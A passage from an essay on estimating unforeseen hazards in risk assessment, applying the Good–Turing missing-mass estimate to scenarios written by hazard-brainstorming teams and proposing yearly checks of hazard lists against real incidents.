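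The Good–Turing estimate is a second counterexample. McAllester and Schapire assume an unknown distribution on an "unknown set of objects" and still prove bounds on the total probability of the unseen objects. Carpenter and colleagues themselves model unimagined events as a separate random process, with rates and losses, before setting it aside.

Their argument is stronger for losses. An underwriter can't estimate the cost of a catastrophe without knowing something about what happens in it, and the loss model needs a cost for every event. Description also matters for dividing up the catch-all. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the many results on missing mass apply only to the total probability of everything unseen, so they would not help an analyst compare two particular hazards. Without a description, a reserve's probability is therefore hard to estimate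 and its cost even harder, but that is not a reason to leave the reserve out of the sum.

### Counting scenarios instead of incidents

The two methods could be combined, although Carpenter and colleagues do not propose this. Suppose ten teams separately write five scenarios each. Another group sorts the fifty scenarios into kinds and finds ten kinds that occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate then gives about a 20% chance that the next scenario from a similar team will be of a new kind, so it would be too early to stop. If a hundred scenarios contained only two such kinds, the chance would be 2%, and further work by similar teams would probably add little.

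This percentage describes what the teams imagine and does not predict what will happen. Teams that have read the same reports could all run out of ideas while missing the same hazard, which is partly why Carpenter and colleagues recommend diverse teams. The percentage would still give a board some evidence of how thorough the search was, unlike a bare statement that experts thought carefully.

A developer could also test its hazard list against actual incidents. It would fix the list and the sorting rules on 1 January, then have outsiders judge at the end of the year how many serious incidents fell outside the list. After several years, the developer would know how often its lists had missed something and whether the Good–Turing estimate had predicted that rate. The record would cover incidents much smaller than a catastrophe, so analysts would still have to judge how often a missed hazard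 leads to a catastrophe.
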